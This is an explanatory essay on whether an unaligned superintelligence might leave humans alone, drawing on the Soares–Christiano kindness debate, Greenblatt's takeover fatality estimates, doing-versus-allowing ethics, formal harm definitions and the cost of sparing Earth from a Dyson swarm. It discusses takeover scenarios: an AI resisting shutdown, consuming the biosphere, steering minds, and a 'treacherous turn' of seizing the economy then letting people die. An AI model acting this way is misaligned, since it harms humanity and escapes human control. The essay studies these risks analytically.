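# Non-interference as a minimal form of AI kindness toward humans

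## What would it mean for a superintelligent AI to leave humans alone?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including gaining and keeping power. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers, or humanity at large, would want it to have. An AI could be only one of these, but the worry is about a system that is both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual version of this worry. Such a system could end up pursuing goals that no human desires, and it would have a strong incentive to stop anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would thwart almost any aim it might have.

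A superintelligent AI that left humans alone would not kill, coerce or remake people or destroy what they live on, but it would have no duty to help them. Many people hope for this kind of non-interference when they ask why an AI would bother with humans at all, since the universe is large and a machine with strange goals could pursue them elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hear this question often and answer it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement phrases it as "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" in *Resources for Chapter 5*. Non-interference is far less than most people want from AI, though it may still be more than an unaligned one would give.

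### Why indifference is not enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gives several reasons why a superintelligent AI that neither likes nor dislikes people would still end up killing everyone. One is that living things hold energy. He recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use the biosphere as well as the far larger energy sources of the Sun and asteroids, because it can take any source that yields more energy than collecting it uses. Surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, called a Dyson swarm, would also freeze the Earth, even if the AI never touched anyone. Finally, people who have just built one superintelligence might build a second, which could pose a real threat to the first.

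Soares compares humans with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Horses that are no longer economically useful survive because some people enjoy having them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, found the same basic argument in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. In this argument, a very capable AI gathers resources for its own goals and displaces humans, because most possible goals have no place for them.

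If this is right, an AI with the Sun within reach wouldn't leave people alone by default. It would need a reason to work around them. One possible reason is self-interest. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It considers four cases: humans can still impose credible sanctions on the AI; the AI is too strong for that but competes with rivals for what humans produce; the AI has no rivals; and the AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future, which the paper calls the bleakest case. The other possible reason is that the AI cares about people, if only slightly.

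### A millionth and a trillionth

In 2023 Soares published *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* on the forum LessWrong, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments. People still go back to the argument that followed. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprinted much of it because its author felt that something in it was still unresolved.

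Christiano claims that humans care a little about the preferences of the agents they meet, even powerless ones. For example, people care a bit about actual cows getting what cows want, beyond liking how cows look, and they kill cows for some purpose, not for arbitrarily small reasons. He calls this "kindness", though he admits the word isn't great, and measures it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want.

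Christiano thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to kindness toward weaker beings. Soares and Yudkowsky, as he reads them, think it about 90% likely that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. He finds it strange to be so confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* he calculates that a trillionth would be about $100 a year for the whole of humanity, and notes that people would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks even tiny shares matter because sparing humans would take only around a billionth of the AI's resources or less.

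Christiano's main argument that an AI might be slightly kind is that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and such slight kindness is hardly a disadvantage, so selection barely pushes against it. He adds that developers train AI systems to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind, and in settings where kindness to humans is rewarded. He thinks this explanation is at least as good as the ones people give for how evolution made humans kind. He does find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dumb, whereas AI training continues as the system gets smarter, and it could eventually remove kindness if kindness were a real liability during training. He also puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at roughly 50%.

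This argument rests on a single case, humans, which is enough to make near-certainty look rash but not to show how common kindness is among minds in general. Some people in the thread also doubted that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano saw in them. One commenter, for example, loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind at all if the future had no chickens.

Soares's reply also challenges the human example. He renames the trait "pseudokindness", meaning that an agent gives some weight to the preferences of weak agents that already exist, and he calls an agent "pico-pseudokind" if it spends a trillionth of its resources that way. He concedes that an AI which spent a trillionth in precisely the right way would give living humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that it would find the right way. A pico-pseudokind AI might hand out wishes,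 and perhaps only the most careful people would stay alive and well after using theirs. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and it is unclear whether that would involve letting the baby grow up. Soares wants the AI to satisfy something close to what people would choose if they knew more and had thought for longer (Yudkowsky's term is "coherent extrapolated volition"), but that is one of very many ways to interpret their preferences.

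He also denies that humans are pseudokind even at the level of a millionth. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led to the fish "ascending and learning the meaning of friendship". This is a problem for any argument that an AI would leave humans alone because doing so takes few resources, since the AI might still prefer a similar option.

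### The young aliens

In Soares's second case, humans meet a young alien civilisation and can do one of three things: fulfil the aliens' desires, leave them alone to mature, or shape their development by teaching them the meaning of friendship. He guesses that humans would teach them friendship.

He means this as evidence that humans are not pseudokind. It also helps distinguish three kinds of treatment that might be called "kindness": fulfilling the aliens' desires, teaching them friendship, and leaving them alone. Fulfilling their desires follows the aliens' own standard, but someone has to decide which desires count. Teaching them friendship follows a human standard. The aliens might be grateful afterwards, but their gratitude would prove little because the teaching would have produced it. Leaving them alone requires a view about what counts as interfering with them, but not about what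 is good for them.

Most of the exchange is about fulfilling desires, which Christiano thinks Soares makes sound much harder than it is. He argues that ordinary people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated the proposed help. They wouldn't need to work out anyone's extrapolated volition to avoid killing the creatures. He adds that, in practice, respecting preferences often involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination. Soares replies that he is less worried about gifts the creatures would hate than about a series of gifts they would welcome. They might endorse every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He points out that teenagers often hold bad philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power.

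A commenter then asked whether the worst case was just leaving the aliens alone, since someone afraid of ruining their preferences could decline to give them any power or wisdom. If the fear is that humans would misjudge how the aliens would want to grow and change, the commenter saw no reason why a person who cares about the aliens couldn't care about that too. Another participant called strict non-intervention the "zeroth approximation" of pseudokindness, and described it as letting someone and their surroundings run indefinitely as a closed system on some allotment of computing power.

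The commenter's suggestion avoids the problem of Soares's run of welcome gifts, because there are no gifts. But it would only persuade a helper who is unsure. A human convinced that friendship would do the aliens good would have no such reason to hold back, nor would an AI with firm ideas about how people should be. The analogy also doesn't fully fit an AI's situation. Humans who come across an inhabited planet can leave it alone by flying on, but an AI that developed on Earth and wants the Sun can't do the equivalent. To leave humans alone, it would have to give something up for as long as there are humans, and somebody would have to supply even the closed system's allotment of computing power.

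The thread moved Soares somewhat towards the view that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them to suit its preferences. He thought Christiano's line of argument plausibly supported odds of at least 1 in 1,000 for that outcome. People would survive, but the AI would interfere with them about as deeply as possible.

### A ladder of restraint and care

"Does it kill everyone?" is therefore too coarse a question. The things people might ask of a powerful AI can go in a rough order, from the least demanding to the most:

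1. Not killing. Even this needs a definition. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), counts it as death if an AI changes someone, without informed consent, into an extremely different person. He also counts scanning a person's brain and running it as software, unless the person agreed or would be fine with it on reflection.
2. Not destroying the conditions of life. An AI could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, a case Greenblatt takes seriously because it would be cheaper for the AI than preserving the Earth.
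3. Not steering minds. This rules out coercion and rewired brains, and also slower kinds of influence. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that lets humanity grow and change but keeps its thumb on the scales.
4. Guarding against third parties, meaning rival AIs and perhaps other humans. The same page has an AI that digitises everyone's brain, puts the results in a simulated environment and leaves them be. The first people to master the environment become dictators until the stars die out.
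5. Providing resources, such as energy, medicine or knowledge. The wish-granting AI belongs here.
6. Rescuing people from harms the AI did not cause, such as a disease or an asteroid.

Non-interference means that an AI does not kill humans, destroy the conditions they need to live, or steer their minds. It does not require the AI to provide for humans or rescue them. Whether it includes protecting them is open to dispute. An AI that destroyed a hostile rival in deep space would protect humans without interfering with them. An AI that stopped one group of humans from enslaving another would interfere with some of them, though most people would still want it to act.

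Even the steps that non-interference plainly includes are hard to define precisely. Suppose the AI builds its swarm of solar collectors around the sun but leaves a gap so that light reaches the Earth. Whether it has spared people a harm or given them something depends on the baseline, the state of affairs against which one judges whether an act harmed people, helped them or left them as they were. Blocking the light harms people if the baseline is the Earth before the AI arrived, when they already had that light, but leaving the gap is a gift if the baseline is what the AI would have built had there been no humans. It is also hard to define what leaving people's minds alone would involve. All conversation changes people somewhat, and an AI able to predict what each sentence would do to a listener might be unable to say anything neutral.

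It is also hard to say what leaving humans alone means for their descendants. Somebody with the chicken commenter's attitude could leave every living chicken in peace and be content for no more to be born. An AI could treat humans the same way, and Soares describes a pleasant but "ultimately-childless" future as one form that pseudokindness might take. The AI would not be interfering if people chose to stop having children, but preventing births would be coercion even if it killed nobody.

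The steps are ordered by how much each asks for, but an AI could do well on a higher step while failing a lower one. An AI that teaches people the meaning of friendship, whether they like it or not, cares more about them than one that ignores them, but it is steering their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with a drive a bit like conservationism, which preserves a version of humanity that it has edited to suit its taste. They note that humans who love nature might similarly edit out the parasites. So a little more care doesn't reliably bring more restraint, and an AI might in principle have a good deal of restraint and hardly any care.

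### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people might survive, but they still think it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and kills everyone. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data. That tendency seems to them a human quirk, perhaps caused by peer pressure and a tribal past. If an AI did acquire a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences would distort it.

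Greenblatt, by contrast, guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive at the time die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or because some other party would offer them something in return. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or in a race with one another. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough for people to survive the AIs' industrial expansion. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of the AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

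No experiment has shown whether 70% or 10% is closer to the truth, and these estimates are mostly judgements about what sort of minds training produces. They are also estimates of survival, and the chance of being left alone must be lower. Greenblatt's broad definition of death includes the worst kinds of remaking, but his figures count people who live through the takeover in a shelter as survivors, even if the oceans are gone. Neither Greenblatt nor *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a separate number for the chance of being left alone.

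By June 2026 the dispute over slight kindness had become part of a larger one. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Steven Byrnes puts Yudkowsky and Soares on one side, who expect a superintelligence to be "not even slightly nice" unless there is a breakthrough in alignment. He puts almost everyone who works on or studies large language models on the other side. Some of them worry a great deal about AIs that scheme against their makers, but they would expect the trouble to come from races between developers, careless programmers or bad actors.

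*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, proposes designing superintelligence to be humble about its own views, cautious about disruption and unwilling to act without the support of others. One of his models is ancient Daoism, which he interprets as preferring to let things be rather than intrude on them. A Daoist superintelligence might view humans much as a nature lover views wild animals, and let nature take its "sometimes painful course" without stepping in for its own benefit or theirs. Such an AI would value humans and hold non-interference as an ideal, so it would not rescue them.

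In the comments, Jared Harris thought the Daoist attitude might be unstable. It could slide into preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the less powerful, or into manipulating them invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. An anonymous commenter objected more harshly that an AI that sees people as wildlife has an almost unlimited licence to experiment on them or manage them. The commenter preferred an AI embedded in human society, which would have to treat people as ends in themselves but could hardly leave them alone.

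## Why is a duty not to harm thought to ask less than a duty to help?

An AI that saw people the way a nature lover sees wild animals would try not to harm them but would let them die of disease. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could decently treat other people that way. Much of their vocabulary comes from Philippa Foot's essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot distinguishes negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from positive duties, such as the duty to look after one's children or ageing parents. She extends "positive duty" to include charity, which people owe only loosely or not at all.

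In each of Foot's best-known cases, the choice is between one death and five. A judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from a track with five workers onto a track with one. Most people think the driver should steer toward the one worker, but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing anyone. Foot argues that the driver has two negative duties and can't keep both, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would be injuring someone to help others.

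A rival explanation is that the judge aims at a death and the driver only foresees one. Foot tests it with a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the fumes would kill a patient in another room who can't be moved. Nobody would be aiming at that death, yet making the gas still seems wrong. She doesn't think allowing harm is always the lesser wrong, since a parent who starves a child is as much a murderer as one who uses poison. But she thinks it would be nonsense to deny a moral difference between letting strangers abroad starve and sending them poisoned food.

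Foot claims that negative duties are stricter, meaning that breaking one takes more justification. People who hope an AI would leave them alone need a different claim, that keeping a negative duty requires little sacrifice. The two properties usually go together, because people readily accept a strict duty that requires almost no sacrifice, but a duty can have one without the other.

### Doing harm and allowing it

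Foot later distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in a harmful sequence of events. A person does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to step in or by removing an obstacle that was holding the sequence back.

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks instead whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action, either the agent's own or that of an object serving the agent's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives his example of a passenger who could stop a train before it hits a person on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person, although he never moves. By the same reasoning, an AI that let its mining machines keep rolling toward a town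 would kill the people there.

Quinn also argues that negative rights must take priority if people's bodies are to be their own. If others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he lost, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show anything special about negative rights, since one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to fill the gap by arguing that owning one's body means both that others must not intrude on it and that one does not have to put it at their service whenever they need it.

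Frances Kamm notes that when an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life he would have had through the agent's help, and saving him would have imposed on the agent. The second point may matter less for machines. Kamm observes that a prohibition on harm applies to machines as well as people if it rests on the victim's status, but might not apply to a machine without experiences if it rests on the agent's personal point of view. A woman can refuse to spend her whole life rescuing strangers because it is her life, but a superintelligence without experiences would need some other reason for not helping.

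### Why restraint looks cheap

The argument that restraint costs less than help has four premises:

1. An agent can keep a negative duty by doing nothing. Somebody who is asleep isn't robbing anyone.
2. It can keep the duty toward everyone at once. Sparing one person takes no time away from sparing another, whereas a doctor with a single dose of a drug has to choose.
3. It doesn't have to know what people want. A cook has to know what the guests can eat, but nobody has to know that in order not to poison them.
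4. The cost doesn't grow with people's needs. A dying patient is no harder to leave unharmed than a healthy one, and much harder to cure.

If all four hold, caring about people only slightly could be enough for an agent to spare every one of them, even if it would never give up resources to help them. It would also avoid the problem Soares worries about, in which an AI tries to satisfy people's preferences but misreads them.

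Robert Nozick gave the boldest version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he treats rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals to promote. A may not murder B even if that is the only way to stop W from murdering three people. Nozick's reason is that people are separate, each with one life, and there is no larger social being whose gain could make up for B's loss.

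On this view people have no natural right even to protection from murderers, and must get it by agreement, for example by paying for it. Course notes from Pomona College apply this to a sheriff in the position of Foot's judge. He must not kill the innocent man, and he has no duty to save the others, so he faces no conflict of duties. An agent in Nozick's world could therefore satisfy everyone's natural claims against it at once by doing nothing. Positive rights can't always all be satisfied, because there may not be enough food or medicine for everyone.

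### Does the distinction matter morally?

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is the classic argument against the idea that helping is optional. Singer argues that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it means muddy clothes. More generally, he holds that people who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so, however far away the victims are and however many others could help. This principle makes famine relief a very demanding duty for the well-off.

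Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) attacks the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. One proposal is that people do harm when it wouldn't have happened had they never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a king who refuses to feed his younger brother. The king merely lets him starve, but he meets the test for doing harm, because without him the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. Another proposal is that people do harm when it wouldn't have happened had they reacted differently, but that is equally true of someone who watches a swimmer drown. Kagan and Jonathan Bennett both doubt that any account can fit people's judgements and also explain why the distinction should matter. But Kagan rejects one argument for his own side, that a single pair of cases in which killing seems no worse than letting die would show the two to be equal in general.

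The distinction between harming and not helping can look especially odd from the victim's side, since the victim dies either way. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises this worry but also describes a contrast that is hard to give up. Many people would let a bystander stop a driver from running a man over, but not force her to help him.

If Singer is right, an AI that spared humanity but withheld cures it could provide with almost no sacrifice would be doing something seriously wrong. Sparing people could still require less of it than curing them, so his argument affects how much credit the AI deserves but doesn't challenge the four premises. Kagan's argument is a bigger problem, because unless someone can say what doing harm consists of, it isn't clear what the AI has to refrain from.

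### The price of a right

Henry Shue objects to dividing rights themselves into negative ones that require little of others and positive ones that require a lot. In *Basic Rights* (1980) he argues that every basic right comes with three duties: to avoid depriving people of what the right covers, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have lost it. Physical security is the standard example of a negative right, but people enjoy it only where somebody pays for police and courts. Subsistence is the standard example of a positive right, but sometimes the poor could feed themselves if others stopped interfering. In one of Shue's examples, a landowner switches from growing beans to growing flowers for export. Local food prices rise and poor families go hungry, though nobody has taken anything from them.

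Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein make the financial side of this argument in *The Cost of Rights* (1999). Property is worth little to owners who can't rely on police, courts and public records, all of which taxpayers fund. They conclude that every legal right is positive, meaning that the government has to act and spend money to uphold it.

These costs come mostly from dealing with people who don't restrain themselves. A person doesn't need police to keep himself from stealing, and an AI with no rivals could likewise keep Shue's duty not to deprive without maintaining a police force. So the argument that restraint asks little largely survives. But such an AI would give people much less than a right in Shue's sense. They would have one powerful agent's restraint, with nobody to enforce it and no protection from anyone else.

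### When an agent's projects touch everything

In ordinary life, it is usually easier to avoid killing than to save lives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes exceptions. Saving someone by throwing a life preserver takes a second, and a driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree to keep his vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. Doing nothing is easy for someone with little to do. An AI with large ambitions would have to give up all of them to do nothing, so it would have to restrain itself while acting, which is harder.

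Staying still can kill someone. In Bennett's example, a man finds himself sitting on someone's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. Foot's tram driver can't avoid doing harm by staying still either, and he has negative duties toward the people on both tracks. So Nozick's claim that an agent can satisfy everyone at once holds for agents at rest, but may fail for one that already has something heavy in motion.

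Bennett's own account of the distinction makes the problem worse. Roughly, he thinks people do harm when most of the other ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm when most would not have. He thinks killing seems worse because it is normally easy to avoid, since almost anything else the killer might have done would have left the victim alive. But suppose most of the ways an AI could efficiently build an industrial civilisation on Earth would ruin the planet for people. The AI would then have to look for the few plans that wouldn't, and look again each time it changed its plans.

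Small harms raise a further difficulty. Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, applied natural property rights to pollution and found that they forbid far more than their supporters in business would like. David Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of smoke from a fire, which may drift onto a stranger's skin and slightly irritate it. If people have the same strong protection against every infringement, nobody may light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect.

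Nozick saw the problem and allowed some crossings of people's boundaries without their consent, provided that they receive full compensation. That would let an AI build things. But to compensate people fully, the AI would have to work out how much each of them had lost by their own standards and then provide something of equal value to them. Restraint was supposed to make it unnecessary to work out what people want and provide it. Full compensation would also be impossible for anyone the AI killed.

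William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that if reasons against killing are stronger than reasons for saving, people should do as little as possible. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act affecting 700,000 days of people's lives has probably altered a conception. The new people and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, and the shopper has no reason to expect more of one than of the other. But if reasons against killing are stronger, the deaths prevented don't make up for the deaths caused, and the shopper should stay at home.

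MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd. They think the most promising way for believers in a special duty not to harm to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. A prohibition on harm, taken to its limit, would then lead to an extensive duty to help. Charlotte Unruh offers a less drastic reply. She argues that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act, judged in advance, increases somebody's risk. The shopper doesn't knowingly put any particular person at greater risk, so the shopper may go out. Her reply would give a superintelligence much less leeway, because it could predict fairly well who would freeze if it enclosed the Sun.

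It may still be true that restraint doesn't require more sacrifice as people's needs grow, but the sacrifice does grow with the agent's reach. A giver can do as it likes with whatever it doesn't give away, while a constraint applies to every project. Most people hardly notice the duty not to kill because so few of their plans would kill anyone. An AI that wanted the Earth's metals and the Sun's light would run into that duty constantly. It might still give up only a tiny share of its resources, as Christiano expects, but the fact that it could comply by doing nothing is no reason to think so.

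### Harm compared with what?

If an AI building a swarm of solar collectors left a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth, this might count as helping people or merely as not harming them, depending on the baseline. Kamm's account seems to set the baseline at what the victim has independently of the agent's help. This works for strangers who have just met, but less well once they have come to rely on each other.

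Jeff McMahan has studied when withdrawing help counts as doing harm and when it counts only as allowing it. In one of his cases, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a poor village, so he phones to prevent it. In another, a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The man on the phone seems only to let people die, while the enemy kills. On McMahan's account, withdrawing protection counts as merely allowing harm if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and it either needs more from that person or is not yet working.

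A commenter on Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) proposed a counterexample to the idea that an AI is safe if it respects boundaries, meaning the layers, such as a person's skin, that separate living systems from their surroundings. In the example, an AI takes over the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run things for themselves, then stops maintaining the machines and watches the people die. The commenter calls this an "evil treacherous turn", even though the AI never crosses a boundary.

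Under McMahan's tests, the AI merely allows the deaths, because it supplied the maintenance itself and would have to keep supplying it. One could object that people once had their own economy, which the AI did not provide, and that the AI harmed them by replacing it. But if people welcomed the automation and lost their skills through disuse, it is hard to identify when the AI took anything from them.

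Nathan Hanna describes a case that may be a closer comparison. Someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim before afternoon tea. Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning even if the alternative is to save five other people from drowning. In his view, then, failing to stop one's own earlier act from killing someone is worse than an ordinary failure to help. If making people helpless was like poisoning the pot, the AI has to keep the machines running, but the comparison is weaker if it was more like an overgenerous favour.

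A commenter in the same thread argues instead that an AI that promised to support people and then broke the agreement stole from them, and that theft violates a boundary. But an AI that put every competitor out of business by offering cheaper goods may never have promised anything, so this argument may not apply to it. The commenter also wonders whether the theory needs a rule to minimise boundary violations overall, but dislikes how close that comes to utilitarianism. Nozick would have rejected such a rule.

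### A formula with a blank in it

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) try to define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it. They imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment, so an algorithm that compares only survival rates would rank them equally. But the 20 who die after the first treatment would have died anyway, whereas 10 of the 20 who die after the second would have lived if the doctor had left them alone.

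Their definition captures this by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If U is the value of the actual outcome to the person affected and U* is its value under the default, then

harm = the expected value of max(0, U* − U).

Benefit is defined the same way, with U and U* swapped. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0 and the second has 0.1. Richens and colleagues also prove that the expected gain from an action, compared with the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that only maximises expected value will therefore accept any extra harm for an equal extra benefit. To change that, they multiply harm by 1 + λ, where λ measures the agent's aversion to harm. This formalises something like Foot's asymmetry, though a side constraint like Nozick's would require an infinite λ.

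Two of the formula's inputs matter for an AI trying to leave people alone, and one is U, the person's own preferences. An AI can probably guess that people would rather not freeze, but for anything subtler it has to know what they want. The third premise in the argument that restraint requires little of an AI therefore holds only for crude harms. Quinn's account similarly requires knowing what the person wants, because the right against harm lapses when the person wishes to undergo it, as a surgical patient does.

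The other input is the default. Richens and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If not giving is the default, she has done him no harm. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and she harms him by keeping them. The formula is the same in both cases, so the difference in verdict comes entirely from the default, which the user has to supply first.

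The solar swarm works the same way. If sunlight is worth 1 to people and darkness 0, blocking the light does a harm of 1 when the default is no swarm and 0 when the default is a complete swarm. The automated economy has at least three possible defaults. Stopping maintenance is a catastrophe compared with continuing it, or with a world in which the AI never took over, but it does no harm if the default is that the AI supplies no maintenance from now on.

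Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no general method for choosing the default. They consider the freedom to choose a strength, because people who ask whether a treatment is harmful always have some comparison in mind, such as a placebo or standard care. That is reasonable in a hospital, where doctors have guidelines. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern face the same difficulty in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), although they define harm using a default level of well-being rather than a default action. They note that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, for instance in cases of euthanasia, and will then disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

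Lakin has suggested that boundaries could define what counts as harm. Lakin starts from the premise that nobody can count on forcing others to do things they haven't agreed to. By default, each person controls what lies inside their own boundary and doesn't interfere with what lies inside anyone else's. Any further duties come from a limited number of agreements. A farmer who can't save a heart-attack victim has done no harm, but a doctor who has agreed to treat the patient and walks away has. Lakin counts laws that require people to rescue strangers as agreements too, arguing that people in some sense accept these laws by living in the society that has them.

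This works well for Alice and Bob, with or without the prepayment, but less well for the Sun, which is outside every person's body and every national border. An AI could cut off sunlight without crossing anyone's boundary, unless the boundary surrounds all life on Earth and includes the light it depends on. The appeal to agreements is doubtful too. Nozick, who wanted as few positive duties as possible, wrote that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". Few people have made an explicit agreement with a superintelligence, and living under one hardly counts as accepting its terms.

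## What would it cost a superintelligence to spare the Earth?

The easiest part of the price to calculate is the sunlight. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance D to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πD². The Earth's share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)².

With a radius of 6,370 km and a distance of 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

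In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who think AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which is $77 out of about $170 billion. Arnault won't send a stranger $77, even though his fortune is big too. He could spend that much on a cookie, but Yudkowsky thinks whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

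Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently, but it assumes that both will continue to exist. It doesn't imply that people could make more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could.

Several readers disliked the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so it would have been right to guess that he would spare a little for the less fortunate. Another thought it mattered that people would only be asking to keep something they already have, and expected the real Arnault to grant a request like that. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, and has no particular reason to choose the person asking.

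### A gap in the swarm

The $77 price is right only if the AI can let through exactly the light that hits the Earth and collect the rest. *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes how machines could build a Dyson swarm by taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into mirrors, which would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. The first mirrors would power the mining for the next batch, so the work would speed up exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels and take five years to process each batch of rock and put it in orbit. They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four.

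In *Welfare Biology and AI* (2026), Dawn Drescher calculates how the swarm would affect the Earth. Sunlight would hardly change for 27 years, fall by a few per cent in the 28th, and almost disappear over the last two or three. The surface would then freeze within months, though the oceans would take centuries. To prevent this, the AI could leave an empty band around the swarm so that no mirror crossed the line between the Sun and the Earth. Drescher calculates that the band would reduce the swarm's output by 4 parts in 100,000. If the mirrors had thrusters and could move out of the way instead, the loss would shrink to 5 parts in 10 billion, but the mirrors would be heavier and take longer to build.

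Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as the Earth, so people would see only a thin strip of it through a band as narrow as Drescher's. To leave the whole Sun visible, a hole at Mercury's distance needs a radius of about 430,000 km. That is 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm if the hole follows the Earth around, and 0.7% if the AI leaves a permanent band. Most of the light passing through would miss the Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. The least the AI could lose is therefore the Earth's share of the sunlight. Without those collectors, a hole that follows the Earth would lose about 30,000 times as much.

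Leaving a gap for sunlight may not be enough to spare the Earth, because collectors warm up and give off infrared. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of their book's supplement, that this infrared would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels only if the sphere extended beyond the Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors would deliver about a third of the Sun's power. Part of that difference is due to the solar system's limited supply of material for panels, not to sparing people. Still, a design that the Earth can tolerate might require the AI to give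 up far more power than it would by letting sunlight through.

The AI would also have to maintain the gap in the swarm. As Drescher points out, collectors fail and drift, so even a swarm built to spare the Earth would gradually darken it without upkeep.

### The planet as fuel and raw material

Living things do hold energy, as Soares says, but they add little to the total. If burning the biosphere released as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, the Sun would still emit that much in less than a thousandth of a second. Drescher calculates that fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would release as much energy as the Sun does in about half a day, and that the uranium and thorium in the continental crust would add roughly another half-day's worth.

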